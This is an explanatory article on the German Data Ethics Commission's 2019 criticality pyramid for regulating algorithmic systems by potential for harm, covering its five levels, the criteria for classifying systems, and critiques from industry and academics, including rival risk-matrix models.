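# The German Data Ethics Commission's Criticality Pyramid: Five Levels of Risk for Algorithmic Systems

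## What did the Data Ethics Commission propose?

The criticality pyramid is a scheme for regulating algorithmic systems according to the harm they could do. The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission, or DEK), an expert body that advised the German federal government, proposed it on 23 October 2019 in its final report, the Opinion. Systems at the lowest of the pyramid's five levels would face no special rules, those further up would face increasingly strict ones, and the law would ban those at the top completely or in part. The DEK wanted the European Union, which then had no general law on artificial intelligence, to enact the scheme.

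### Mandate and members

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the parties forming the new German government, the CDU, CSU and SPD, promised to appoint a data ethics commission. Within a year, it was to propose a framework for data policy and for the handling of algorithms, AI and digital innovation. The parties hoped that settling the ethical questions would speed up digital development. Marit Hansen, a commission member and the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, recounts this history in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in FIfF-Kommunikation, a journal for socially engaged computer scientists. In June 2018 the interior and justice ministries submitted questions on three topics: forecasting and decision-making by algorithm, AI, and data. The government formally set up the commission on 18 July 2018 and gave it one year.

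The Data Ethics Commission's task, according to its official German summary, was to develop ethical benchmarks and concrete recommendations for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity. The commission did not draft a law, so much of what it wrote about the pyramid is advice to a future legislator, who would still have to work out the details.

The commission had sixteen members. Its chairs were two professors, Christiane Wendehorst, a civil lawyer at the University of Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a medical ethicist at the University of Cologne. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) each had a seat. Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European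 Commission's justice directorate, were also members, as were a software engineer, the founder of a data science company, a theologian and a professor of ethics in information technology. Lawyers were the largest group. Hansen remarks that, despite the commission's name, only a few members had thorough training in ethics, though she thought the emphasis on law suited the task.

The commission's members met for at least two days every month, unpaid and alongside their ordinary jobs, and wrote a 240-page report with 75 recommendations. The first 35 concern data. The pyramid comes from the other 40, which concern algorithmic systems.

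The members adopted the recommendations by consensus. In the slides for a later talk, *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission aus Sicht der Datenschutzaufsicht*, Hansen (2021) listed "dissenting votes" among the things the Opinion does not contain. She also described how the members reworked the wording until everything was acceptable enough to everyone. The president of the industry federation and the head of the consumer federation therefore endorsed the same five levels. Unanimity of that sort tends to make the wording less precise, which seems to be partly why the Opinion has many clauses with "may" and "such as".

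### Why "algorithmic systems" and not only AI

The government had asked about AI as a separate topic, but the commission's members declined to treat it as one. The official English summary, the BfDI's *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), calls AI "merely one among many possible variants of an algorithmic system", with many of the same ethical and legal problems as the others.

Credit scoring shows why this is sensible. A rejected applicant is no better off if the score came from a simple points table instead of a neural network, but a company could avoid a law limited to AI by using the points table. In Recommendation 72, the Commission likewise asked for a review of liability law that would not be limited to narrowly defined technologies such as machine learning.

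The members also chose the word "system" deliberately. Hansen explains in FIfF-Kommunikation that the code is only one component, and that they also meant the surrounding technology and the way an organisation works with it. She gives the example of the spam filter. Many people don't know how their filter's algorithm works, but they can still reasonably use it, because a safeguard exists outside the code: the filter can move suspicious messages to a folder that the user checks now and then. In Recommendation 36, the Commission accordingly asks regulators to consider the whole "sociotechnical system", including all the people involved, from the choice of training data to everyday use and later corrections.

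Existing law also had a gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, but an algorithmic system can wrong people even when it uses only non-personal data. Those people have no recourse under data protection law.

The members went on to distinguish three kinds of decision, according to how human and machine divide the work. They mention a bank's credit check in their recommendations on liability, and the same case can illustrate all three:

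- **Algorithm-based decision.** A human decides, relying wholly or partly on information that an algorithm has calculated. A loan officer reads the applicant's score together with her payslips and makes up his own mind.
- **Algorithm-driven decision.** A human still decides, but the system's output shapes the decision so strongly that it restricts the human's real freedom to choose. The loan officer may overrule the score in theory, but he has a few minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score to his manager.
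- **Algorithm-determined decision.** The consequence follows automatically, with no human decision in the individual case. The bank's website refuses the loan.

The distinction matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2019 that rule clearly applied to the website, but it was doubtful whether it applied to the hurried loan officer. In Recommendation 52, the Commission observed that algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems can influence people's lives almost as much as fully automatic ones, and it wanted to protect people there too. In return, it would have replaced the prohibition with a more flexible, risk-based regime, so the law would cover more of companies' systems but prohibit fewer of them outright.

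### The five levels

Recommendation 36 contains the principle behind the pyramid: "the greater the potential for harm, the more stringent the requirements". Potential for harm combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The commission left it to the legislator to write the test for assigning a system to a level. The measures accumulate, so a system at Level 4 is also subject to the measures for Levels 2 and 3.

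| Level and name | Measures | Firm or optional? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Applications with zero or negligible potential for harm | No special measures; the general quality rules for all products still apply | Firm |
| 2: Applications with some potential for harm | Labelling; a published risk assessment; disclosure to supervisory bodies; checks and audits after the fact; information rights for the people affected | Labelling is firm; Recommendation 49 makes the risk assessment a legal duty; the others are options |
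| 3: Applications with regular or significant potential for harm | In addition, ex-ante approval | Optional |
| 4: Applications with serious potential for harm | In addition, stricter oversight and transparency, up to publication of the factors, their weightings, the data and the decision-making model; an "always-on" live interface for supervisors | Stricter duties are firm; publication and the interface are optional in English, firmer in German |
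| 5: Applications with an untenable potential for harm | Complete or partial ban | Firm |

The members expected many systems to stay at the lowest level. In *Datenethikkommission revisited*, Wendehorst (2024) still listed this large "green area" among the pyramid's main features. The English version limits the level to systems with "zero or negligible" potential for harm. The German wording, "ohne oder mit geringem", is closer to "no or low" and would include a few more systems.

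Recommendation 45 would require operators to label algorithmic systems from Level 2 upwards, making clear whether, when and to what extent they are using one. The duty would apply at every level if people might mistake a machine for a human in a way that matters ethically. A harmless Level 1 chatbot that passes for a person would therefore need a label, although the pyramid places no other requirements on it.

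Specific regulation begins at Level 2, where the recommendations differ slightly on risk assessments. Recommendation 40 says that regulation "can and should" start here as needed, and that the instruments "may include" an obligation to produce and publish a risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, later checks and rights of access for those affected. Recommendation 49 calls it "appropriate and reasonable" to require a risk assessment by law from every operator from Level 2 upwards. The natural way to reconcile the two is to let the more specific recommendation govern, so a legislator following the Opinion could omit later checks for a given class of Level 2 systems but would still have to require the published assessment.

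The assessment would have to cover risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, and property, as well as the risk of discrimination. It would apply even to systems that process no personal data. Operators would also have to include measures of the quality and fairness of their data and the accuracy of their model, such as its error rates overall and for particular groups. The bank in the example would have to find out and publish whether its score is wrong more often for some groups of applicants than for others.

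At Level 3, the Commission adds ex-ante approval, in which an authority examines or licenses a system before anyone may use it. This is the largest step in the pyramid, since the Level 2 measures all let an operator start using a system first and answer questions later. It is also among the most tentatively worded. The Commission writes in Recommendation 41 that licensing procedures "may be justified", and in Recommendation 54 that licensing or "preliminary checks" by supervisory institutions "would be useful" for Levels 3 and 4. It never says that every Level 3 system must have a licence, and a preliminary check could be much less demanding than licensing.

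The German text states the Level 4 requirements more firmly than the English version. In the BfDI's English version, these applications "should be subject to enhanced oversight and transparency obligations", which "may extend" to publishing the factors in the calculation, their weights, the pool of data and the decision-making model. For a scoring system, this would mean telling the public which facts about a person count and how much. A live interface, through which the authority could monitor the system continuously, "may also be required". In the German text, the Datenethikkommission demands ("fordert") both the stricter duties, up to and including publication, and the possibility of continuous official control through the interface. The German should carry more weight because the English is a translation, but even the German diagram of the pyramid introduces the interface with "z. B."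 (for example).

Under Recommendation 48, journalists and researchers could gain access to certain information about systems that affect society as a whole, with safeguards for the operator. The Commission thought an unconditional right of access was worth considering for Level 4 systems used by the State.

The Commission does not hedge in this way about Level 5. In Recommendation 42, which is a single sentence, it writes that a complete or partial ban "should be imposed".

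Some further duties increase with criticality, but the summary does not assign them to a numbered level. Companies and authorities that run "critical" systems would have to name a contact person for the regulator, much as companies of a certain size must already appoint a data protection officer. Operators of sensitive applications would have to log the program runs of software that may cause lasting harm. The choice of liability rules would also depend partly on how critical the system is.

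### An EU regulation and its supervisors

Although the German government commissioned the Opinion, Recommendation 43 proposes an EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR in English, EUVAS in German). An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it. This regulation would be horizontal, meaning that a single law would cover all sectors. It would set general rules on which systems are admissible and how operators must design them, and on transparency, the rights of people affected, technical and organisational safeguards, and supervision.

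A law that general cannot set exact requirements for hospitals or banks, so the members wanted sectoral rules beneath it, some from the EU and some from the member states, also guided by criticality. Medicine and banking would then have different detailed requirements but a common way of judging how dangerous a system is.

The commission left the boundary between the new regulation and the GDPR open, and in Recommendation 44 it called for a debate on the question during drafting. It noted that algorithmic systems can endanger property, bodily integrity or equal treatment without processing any personal data, so the new regulation would need its own scope. The regulation might also need to be more flexible than data protection law and vary more with risk. The commission did not settle how the two regimes should treat a system that falls under both, such as one used for credit checks.

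In Recommendation 55, the Commission proposed giving the main supervisory tasks to the sectoral authorities that already know their field, rather than to a single algorithm regulator. A financial regulator would oversee a bank's systems, and a medical regulator would oversee a hospital's diagnostic software. Germany would create new institutions only where necessary. However, an authority that understands lending may have nobody who can read a machine-learning model, let alone monitor one through a live interface. Recommendation 56 therefore proposes a national centre of competence for algorithmic systems, which would support the sectoral authorities with technical and regulatory expertise without taking over their powers.

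The commission also proposed advisory boards at the sectoral authorities to involve civil society and the companies concerned, and it wanted to keep the German practice of letting consumer associations and competitors go to court. It insisted that the authorities get the necessary money, staff and technical equipment. In Recommendation 2, it had already found that the existing legal instruments for data protection were underused, particularly against dominant companies.

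## How is a system assigned to a level?

A system's level depends on its potential for harm, so whoever classifies it has to estimate how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The Data Ethics Commission listed criteria for both and gave at least one example of each level.

### Severity and likelihood

The criteria take up a single paragraph of the Opinion's English summary. The members gave a mistaken decision as an example of how harm might arise, which leaves room for harm from a system that works exactly as its operator intended. They named five criteria for severity, and the bank's credit score from the previous section can illustrate them:

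- The importance of the rights and interests at stake. The members mentioned privacy, life and physical integrity, and the prohibition of discrimination. A credit score touches on privacy, and on discrimination if it is wrong more often for some groups, but it doesn't threaten anyone's life.
- The harm to each individual, including non-material harm and losses that are hard to express in money. An applicant may lose the flat she wanted to buy, and the humiliation of the refusal counts as well.
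- The number of people the system affects.
- The total amount of harm.
- The harm to society as a whole, which can be much greater than the sum of the individual harms. If every lender's score marks down the residents of one district, shops there may close and the district may decline, and this also hurts people who never applied for a loan.

The likelihood of harm depends on the properties of the system. The Commission listed the algorithm's role in the decision, the decision's complexity and effects, and whether those effects can be reversed. The algorithm's role matters because a human can catch some of its errors. On the bank's website, every wrong score below the cut-off becomes a wrong refusal. A loan officer who also reads the payslips will notice some of the mistakes, though fewer if he is in a hurry. A complex decision can go wrong in more ways, and its errors are harder for an outsider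 to spot.

Effects and reversibility can bear on likelihood because the summary refers to the likelihood that people will actually sustain harm. An error that the bank corrects the next morning may never cause harm, but the correction comes too late if another buyer has taken the flat in the meantime. Both factors also seem to describe how bad the harm is, so reversibility could just as well count under severity. A legislator would have to make sure that nobody counts it twice.

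Severity and likelihood can also depend on whether the State or a private company operates the system, and on how much market power a private operator has. The DEK justified special care by the State with its duty to preserve fundamental rights and to act as a role model. In its recommendations on data, the DEK also noted that people often have no choice about giving information to the State, as with taxes. A taxpayer cannot switch tax offices the way a customer who distrusts one bank's score can switch banks. A borrower is in much the same position as the taxpayer if all lenders buy their scores from one agency. The DEK applied similar reasoning to messenger services and social networks in Recommendation 23, suggesting that any duty to connect with competitors' services should become stricter as a company's market share grows.

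### Why the same software can fall on different levels

Recommendation 36 calls for assessing the whole sociotechnical system, so software cannot be assigned a level on its own. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, likewise defines criticality as a measure of the potential dangers of using an AI system in a specific context.

In FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen ranks spam filters as less critical because users can check the spam folder and recover messages. If a court set the same filter to delete suspicious messages immediately from an inbox that receives appeals with a deadline, a person could lose the right to appeal without ever learning why. The code would be the same, but the deletion would be irreversible, a more important right would be at stake, and the operator would be the State.

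Training data can also make the same system more critical for one operator than for another. A credit model trained on one city bank's customers may make many more errors among farmers, so it could be more critical at a rural bank than at the city bank. The DEK included later evaluation and adjustment in the assessment, and a system's level could change when its operator retrains it, removes a human check or comes to dominate a market.

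This approach gives operators a reason to add safeguards, since a well-designed spam folder can lower a system's level more than a better algorithm can. However, a vendor cannot have its product classified once for all customers, because someone has to assess each use.

### The examples, from a drinks machine to autonomous weapons

In her 2021 slides, Hansen gave examples for all five levels. She placed a drinks vending machine and a controlled spam filter at Level 1 and autonomous weapons at Level 5. For Levels 2 to 4 she used one case, price setting, and made it more critical at each level. Her slides consist of keywords and don't explain these placements, but the criteria suggest plausible reasons for them.

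The DEK saw some potential for harm in a drinks machine's algorithm but placed it at Level 1, which requires no special measures. If the machine fails, the customer loses a euro or two, which the operator can refund, and no fundamental right is at stake. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained in its *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020) that the DEK saw potential for harm even in this case. A spam filter could do more damage, for instance by hiding a job offer, but it also belongs at Level 1 because users regularly check the spam folder, which makes lasting harm unlikely.

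The pricing example begins with an online shop whose prices follow supply and demand. The price of a tent rises before the holidays and falls in autumn, and everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. Each customer loses little, as at the vending machine, but more people are affected and the total harm is greater because one program can set the price of millions of purchases. The decision is also more complex, and customers can't easily tell why a price has changed. Together, these differences place the system in Level 2.

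Next, the shop personalises its prices, using each customer's data to estimate how much they would pay. This mainly changes which rights are at stake. Evaluating information about individuals affects their privacy, and the shop may charge two people different prices because of their age or where they live, which could be discriminatory. The DEK wanted to extend protection against discrimination to group characteristics that the law does not yet cover, which could include a postcode.

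The members had similar worries about personalised insurance premiums, such as those based on data from a "black box" that records how a customer drives. Under Recommendation 7, insurers could not intrude on intimate areas of private life and would have to show a clear causal link between the data and the risk. The law would also limit how far a personalised price may differ from an ordinary one.

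In the last step, the seller has market power. Its program and data may be the same as before, so the criterion that changes is the operator's position. A customer who finds an ordinary shop's personalised price too high can buy the tent elsewhere and suffers no harm. A dominant seller's customers don't have that option, which makes harm more likely, and the seller probably reaches more people too.

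Hansen listed these three steps for Levels 2 to 4 without assigning each one to a level. The obvious reading is one step per level, which puts personalised prices at Level 3 and personalised prices from a dominant seller at Level 4. It is unclear from the example whether a dominant seller's system belongs at Level 2, 3 or 4 if it charges everyone the same price.

Autonomous weapons are extreme on several criteria at once. They threaten the right to life, their effect is irreversible, and no human makes the individual decision to attack. Hansen also wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation that systems which can injure or kill people are far more critical than a spam filter. But danger to life alone cannot put a system in Level 5, because the law would then have to ban the software in ambulances and operating theatres. The difference is presumably that medical software kills through failures, which testing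 can make rarer, while autonomous weapons are designed to kill.

Other candidates for a ban appear in the Opinion's part on data. Recommendation 1 lists ethically indefensible uses of data, including total surveillance, targeted exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and ways of influencing elections that are incompatible with democracy. The recommendation doesn't mention the pyramid, but an algorithmic system built for one of these purposes would be hard to place below Level 5.

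### Special rules for the State, the courts and the media

For some fields, the DEK gave general guidance on the result instead of relying entirely on case-by-case assessment. Under Recommendation 68, public authorities should as a general rule treat their algorithmic systems as particularly sensitive and carry out at least a comprehensive risk assessment. Since the duty to assess risks otherwise begins at Level 2, most state systems would in effect start there. The words "as a general rule" presumably allow exceptions for low-risk systems, such as a vending machine in a ministry's canteen.

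Two other recommendations would restrict the State further, whatever the system's level. Authorities must normally give reasons for each individual decision, and Recommendation 70 notes that this may rule out overly complex systems. Under Recommendation 71, designers of technology that enforces the law automatically should generally let a human override it in a specific case.

The strictest rule applies to courts and law-making, where Recommendation 69 allows algorithmic systems "at most" for peripheral tasks. A system could probably schedule hearings, but it could not decide a case. The members were concerned about the independence of the courts and the democratic process. In practice the rule is a partial ban like those at Level 5, but the DEK based it on the field of use rather than on the severity and likelihood of harm.

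The same recommendation is much more favorable to automation in ordinary administration, especially for services and benefits, where the DEK saw enormous potential. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedures Act permits a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion. The DEK found this too restrictive and recommended that the government cautiously consider widening it. A parent applying for child benefit might then get an automated decision within minutes, as long as the authority had assessed the risks beforehand.

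The DEK also singled out media intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, that act as gatekeepers to democracy. Their main risk is to society. A ranking algorithm that favours one political camp may distort public debate without measurably harming any individual reader. In Recommendation 65, the DEK called for examining possible countermeasures, up to a licensing procedure. It did not specify a level, but licensing appears in the pyramid only from Level 3 upwards, so the members probably meant at least Level 3.

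Recommendation 66 would require the few gatekeeper companies to give users access to an unbiased and balanced selection of posts, at least as an additional option. For smaller or less risky providers, the DEK suggested milder measures, such as information about how they rank news, labels for social bots and a right to post a reply on timelines.

### What the legislator would still have to write

In Recommendation 37, the DEK called for a single model to measure the potential for harm of all algorithmic systems, and asked the legislator to develop the "criteria-based assessment scheme". The scheme was to be based on the Opinion's general principles: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. In Recommendation 39, the DEK described even the division into five levels as only "a useful first stage".

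The criteria have no weights, which matters when they conflict. For example, two systems might each make decisions about a million people. A shop's system overcharges 100,000 of them by 5 euros each, while a bank's system wrongly refuses loans to 50 of them, who lose 10,000 euros each. The total harm is 500,000 euros in both cases, so which system is worse depends on whether the number of victims or the harm to each one counts more. Most people would probably regulate the bank more strictly, but the criteria don't require it.

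The recommendations also don't specify how many victims or how large a loss would move a system from "some" potential for harm to "significant" or "serious", a gap that critics soon noticed. Recommendation 7 similarly leaves the permitted percentage difference between insurance prices "to be determined". The DEK gave no formula for combining likelihood with severity. Risk analysts often multiply the two, but this can score a very rare catastrophe no higher than a frequent nuisance.

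It is also unclear who would apply the scheme. Operators who classify their own systems have an interest in a low level, while authorities would have to examine a vast number of harmless programs. The duty to publish a risk assessment doesn't solve this, because it begins at Level 2, and an operator needs some assessment of the risks to know whether the system is at Level 2. A legislator would probably have to require a short preliminary check from all operators, including those at Level 1, whom the DEK wanted to leave alone.

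Hansen's account of the commission's work helps explain why so much remained open. She writes that people who argue from ethical principles agree very quickly on abstract statements and discover what they need to discuss when they look at the details. The members used concrete scenarios to get past this stage, but they had only a year to cover the whole field of data and algorithms. She thought the recommendations needed to be more concrete, and that this would require involving experts from several disciplines in the legislative process. In digital matters, such involvement was "unfortunately" not yet a given.

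## What did critics object to, and were they right?

The digital industry association Bitkom responded to the recommendations almost one by one in a 46-page paper in April 2020. It supported risk-based regulation and called the pyramid an interesting approach in principle, but expected the DEK's version to create bureaucracy even for non-critical systems. Some academics doubted that five levels were enough, and others had already proposed a rival design or stricter duties.

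### Would regulation start too low?

Bitkom often cited the drinks machine, which the DEK had used to illustrate Level 1. In one passage, Bitkom concluded that even washing machines and vending machines would need regulation, which is a misreading because Level 1 systems face no special measures. Elsewhere, Bitkom described the level correctly and asked a better question, which was whether using a drinks machine as the standard example of a harmless system meant that anything more dangerous would need supervision.

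Bitkom thought the DEK went too far in placing ordinary supply-and-demand pricing in online shops at Level 2. The DEK's reasoning, which Bitkom quotes, was that the potential for harm is usually low but passes the threshold of relevance, for instance because of hidden discrimination. Such harm is possible, since a program that raises prices wherever competition is weak may charge one district more than another without anyone intending it. But if a harm this speculative is enough for Level 2, much everyday commercial software belongs there too, and its operators would have to label it and publish a risk assessment. Bitkom was right that these two examples leave the pyramid's large green area looking rather small, although the spam filter that Hansen later placed at Level 1 suggests a somewhat higher threshold.

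Bitkom also pointed out that a serious risk assessment takes a lot of work and costs small companies and start-ups relatively more. Citing experience with the GDPR's data protection impact assessments, it argued that assessments become redundant for established procedures and make sense only for new procedures with new purposes. The DEK's Recommendation 49 leaves room for this, because it asks only for an "appropriate" assessment. A thousand shops that use the same pricing program in the same way could presumably share one assessment.

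For systems that process personal data, the new assessment would overlap with the one the GDPR requires, which already covers risks to all the rights and freedoms of the people affected. Bitkom saw too little evidence that non-personal data cause enough harm to justify another law. Tobias Matzner, a media scholar at Paderborn University, disagreed in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of experts' comments on the Opinion. He argued that analysts can combine many pieces of data into new, unique characteristics, so the distinction between personal and non-personal data is ineffective.

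There is also a case against raising the threshold very far. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a study published by the consumer federation vzbv, describe how airlines assign seats by algorithm. A survey found that 35 percent of Ryanair customers who had not paid extra sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18 percent. The Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated family members move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the escape route, and slow everyone down. An assessment limited to the individual passenger's loss, which seems a mere annoyance, would have missed this danger.

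### Who draws the lines between the levels?

Bitkom complained that nobody could apply terms such as "some", "regular or significant" and "serious" potential for harm, and that Levels 3 and 4 were especially hard to tell apart. Bitkom was right. In German, Level 3 is for "regelmäßiges oder deutliches" potential for harm and Level 4 for "erhebliches". "Regelmäßig" refers to how often harm occurs, but "deutlich" and "erheblich" both refer to its size and are close to synonyms. An official's choice between those two words could determine whether a company has to publish its decision-making model.

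In the DEK's defence, it had asked the legislator to write the test, and terms like "serious" often get their meaning from official guidance and court rulings. Companies could accept vague terms if an authority told them their level, but the DEK had not said who would assign the levels. Bitkom asked whether operators would declare their own level or an authority would check it beforehand. Christian Grimme, an information systems researcher at the University of Münster, asked in the Science Media Center's collection who would set the levels and whether the process would be democratically legitimate. He also asked whether examiners should test a learning system's algorithm or its data.

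Later authors suggested how an operator could learn its system's level before it has to carry out a risk assessment. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by researchers led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, has an organisation start with a short checklist and carry out a full assessment only if the checklist reveals an ethical problem. Regulators decide which kinds of application belong in which class. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for Plattform Lernende Systeme, would let the State decide wherever it wants binding rules, either by classifying systems itself or by delegating the task to manufacturers or independent bodies. Either solution could have been added to the pyramid.

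Systems that keep learning after approval pose a further difficulty. Bitkom feared that companies would in theory be able to sell only "locked" algorithms, which stop learning, or that an authority would have to examine the others continuously. For Level 4, the DEK had proposed the live interface, which is something like continuous examination. For Level 3, neither Recommendation 41 nor 54 settles how much a system may change before it needs a new approval.

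### Likelihood and the human alternative

Bitkom's clearest error was its claim that the DEK seemed to consider only an abstract potential for harm and not the probability that harm would occur. The DEK's definition of potential for harm includes likelihood. The mistake is understandable, because the recommendations on the levels use the term without defining it, and the definition is in the accompanying text.

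But including likelihood in a definition does not make it measurable. According to Heesen and colleagues, the probability and number of harms from AI systems are mostly unknown in advance. They suggest estimating likelihood from how widely and how often people use a system, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and whether the user can stop it, which is harder if the system passes its errors on to others. Even so, they think AI systems can currently be sorted into concrete levels only to a very limited extent. If they are right, neither the DEK nor anyone else could have supplied the precise thresholds that Bitkom wanted.

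Bitkom had a stronger point when it asked what happens without the algorithm. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and a scoring program wrongly refuses 50. The program does harm, but the bank would do more harm without it. None of the DEK's criteria accounts for the 30 fewer wrong refusals. Bitkom added that a program trained on discriminatory decisions reproduces discrimination that already existed, and that algorithms often help uncover it.

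This omission doesn't matter much for transparency duties, because the Level 2 assessment would require the error rates the bank needs to show that its program is better than its staff. It matters more for approval and bans, since slow approval can keep a worse human procedure in place. The comparison also has to include more than average error rates, because a program repeats the same mistake every time, while an applicant refused by one loan officer may succeed with another. Krafft and Zweig proposed classifying the corresponding "analogue" procedures too and comparing how the law treats them, which would have met Bitkom's objection.

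### One law for all sectors, and trade secrets

Bitkom insisted that regulators should assess risk sector by sector, because developers adapt algorithms to new purposes and combine them with other software. The DEK disagreed less than this suggests, since it also judged each system in its context and wanted sectoral rules and authorities beneath the general EU regulation. Bitkom also warned that sectoral authorities might judge the same tool differently and impose contradictory requirements on its manufacturer. That is a good argument for common principles, and it weakens Bitkom's case for assessing risk by sector.

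Krafft and Zweig also wanted a single general law with details for each field. Such a law risks being too vague. Matthias Kettemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research told the Science Media Center he feared that the EU regulation would remain very abstract.

On trade secrets, Bitkom asked who would receive the information that Level 4 operators must disclose. It could be the whole public, since the duty could extend to publication. The DEK wanted safeguards for operators when journalists and researchers get access to information, but it included none in its recommendation on publishing the factors, weights, data and model. Bitkom was right that the recommendation did not balance disclosure against trade secrets.

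Publication also achieves less than one might expect. Krafft and Zweig describe France's release of its income tax software in 2017. The software had about 1,000 functions and more than 17,000 variables, and was written in the tax authority's own programming language. There was no program to run it until hackathon participants wrote one. For highly critical systems, Krafft and Zweig therefore preferred to give a supervisory body the training data and insight into the learning process, in a form experts can check in a reasonable time. This would protect business secrets better, but it would not let ordinary people see which facts count against them, as the DEK's published factors and weights could.

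### Bitkom's three tiers

Bitkom suggested three tiers instead. The law would directly permit generally uncritical uses and prohibit generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Uses in between would form a grey area, allowed if operators took sufficient technical and organisational measures. If a sector code of conduct backed up these measures, the law would treat the system like an uncritical one.

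Bitkom's three-tier scheme is simpler, and a permitted list would give makers of harmless products more certainty than the DEK's Level 1. However, Bitkom defined "generally critical" no more precisely than the DEK had defined "serious". Nearly all the difficult cases, such as credit scores, medical software and personalised prices, would fall in the grey area, where much would depend on a code that the industry had probably helped to write. In its comments on data use, Bitkom itself warned that codes of conduct must not be paper tigers, especially when companies gain significant advantages by complying. Its scheme offers such an advantage, but Bitkom did not propose who would check compliance.

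### A matrix instead of a pyramid

Bitkom also said it would prefer a risk matrix that distinguishes between areas of use and possible further development. Krafft and Zweig had published a matrix in January 2019, nine months before the Opinion, though with different dimensions. One axis is the harm that wrong decisions could do, including both the total harm to individuals and any further harm to society. The other is the chance of getting a second assessment, from a competing provider or a human.

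In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group, to which Krafft belonged, renamed the axes "intensity of potential harm" and "dependence on the decision". People are less dependent on the decision if a human meaningfully filters the system's decisions, if they can avoid the system or switch to another, or if they can challenge the result.

A system's position on the two axes determines its class. The classes run from 0 to 4, so Class 0 corresponds in rank to Level 1 of the pyramid. Requirements accumulate from class to class, as in the DEK's model. The examples for the first four classes are all recommendation systems, which shows that the same technique can fall anywhere from Class 0 to Class 3 depending on its use.

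| Class | Example | Main requirements | Same rank in the pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Personalised clothing adverts | None in advance; a check if suspicion arises | Level 1 |
| 1 | Search results with little personalisation | Information on quality, learning method and role in the decision; an interface for outside testing | Level 2 |
| 2 | Personalised job adverts | Disclosure of the kinds of data used; quality figures that supervisors can recalculate | Level 3 |
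| 3 | Selection of election adverts | Access for supervisors to the data and learning process; only explainable methods | Level 4 |
| 4 | Autonomous weapons (2020 version) | No learning systems | Level 5 |

A bank's automated credit score shows how the two methods compare. In the pyramid, it probably belongs at Level 3, because a wrong refusal can deprive someone of a home, may be discriminatory, and is hard to reverse in time. Krafft and Zweig likewise call the possible harm to the individual existential. But if other banks use different scores, the applicant can try again elsewhere, so dependence is moderate and Class 2 seems right, which is the same rank as Level 3. If all the banks buy their scores from one agency and nobody reviews refusals, dependence rises and the system moves to Class 3. The DEK's criterion of market power could also raise it to Level 4.

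The two schemes differ more in their consequences than in their rankings. At Level 3, the bank might need approval before using the score, while in Class 2 it would have to open its data and quality figures to scrutiny. Krafft and Zweig rejected an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a general inspection of algorithms like the one for German cars, because nobody can evaluate such a system apart from its social setting. In Class 3, they would also forbid the bank to use a neural network while researchers cannot explain its decisions, a restriction that the DEK did not attach to Level 4. They were more lenient at the lower end, putting ordinary product recommendations in Class 0 because customers can easily go elsewhere. The online shop's supply-and-demand pricing would presumably also fall in Class 0, one rank below its place in the pyramid.

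The matrix usefully shows operators how to reach a lower class. A bank that cannot make a wrong refusal less harmful can still offer a proper human review. Krafft and Zweig also reward openness. They put Google's search engine in Class 1 because more than 4,000 volunteers had donated their search results and the researchers found hardly any personalisation. Such a study was almost impossible for Facebook's news feed, so they assumed greater harm and put it in Class 2.

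But Bitkom's complaint that the DEK's levels have no clear boundaries also applies to the matrix's classes. Its designers acknowledged that people with different viewpoints would place the same system differently, and that the Chinese government would see far less harm in its citizen score than a democracy would. They proposed workshops in which the parties concerned would agree on a system's position.

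The DEK appears to have drawn on the 2019 version. Heesen and colleagues write that the DEK based its model on Zweig and Krafft, citing page 173 of the Opinion. Similarities between the models support this. Both have five steps from no regulation to a ban, consider the whole sociotechnical system, and count harm to society separately from the sum of individual harms. The head of the federation that published the study was also a member of the DEK. The DEK did not keep the second axis, and instead included reversibility and market power among the criteria for a single scale. A single scale is easier to explain but does not show why a system has reached its level.

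Jakob Mökander and colleagues (2023) compared designs of this kind in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*. A switch separates systems that count as AI from those that don't, a ladder ranks systems by risk, and a matrix describes them on several dimensions, such as their context and input data. They use the DEK's pyramid as an example of a ladder and find strengths and weaknesses in all three models. In these terms, Krafft and Zweig's proposal combines a matrix and a ladder, since they describe a system on two dimensions and then assign it to one of five ranked classes.

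### Was the model too weak?

The consumer federation vzbv, whose head had agreed to the Opinion, concentrated on getting governments to act rather than asking for more. Its *Evaluierung*, published in April 2020, examined how far the German government and the European Commission had carried out the recommendations, and vzbv published another review in October.

None of the five academics in the Science Media Center's collection called the pyramid too lenient as a whole. Kettemann found the graduated controls innovative and important, and Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt, called the concept sensible and detailed. But several of the other comments point to weaknesses in the protection.

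Matzner thought the DEK had focused on individuals and their rights and paid too little attention to society. The criteria for severity do include harm to society, but the risks that Recommendation 49 lists for the published assessment, from privacy to property and discrimination, are all risks to individuals. The list is not exhaustive, but a social network could cover every item on it without discussing its effect on elections. Matzner also doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity, and he noted that the DEK had added special requirements for courts and media intermediaries.

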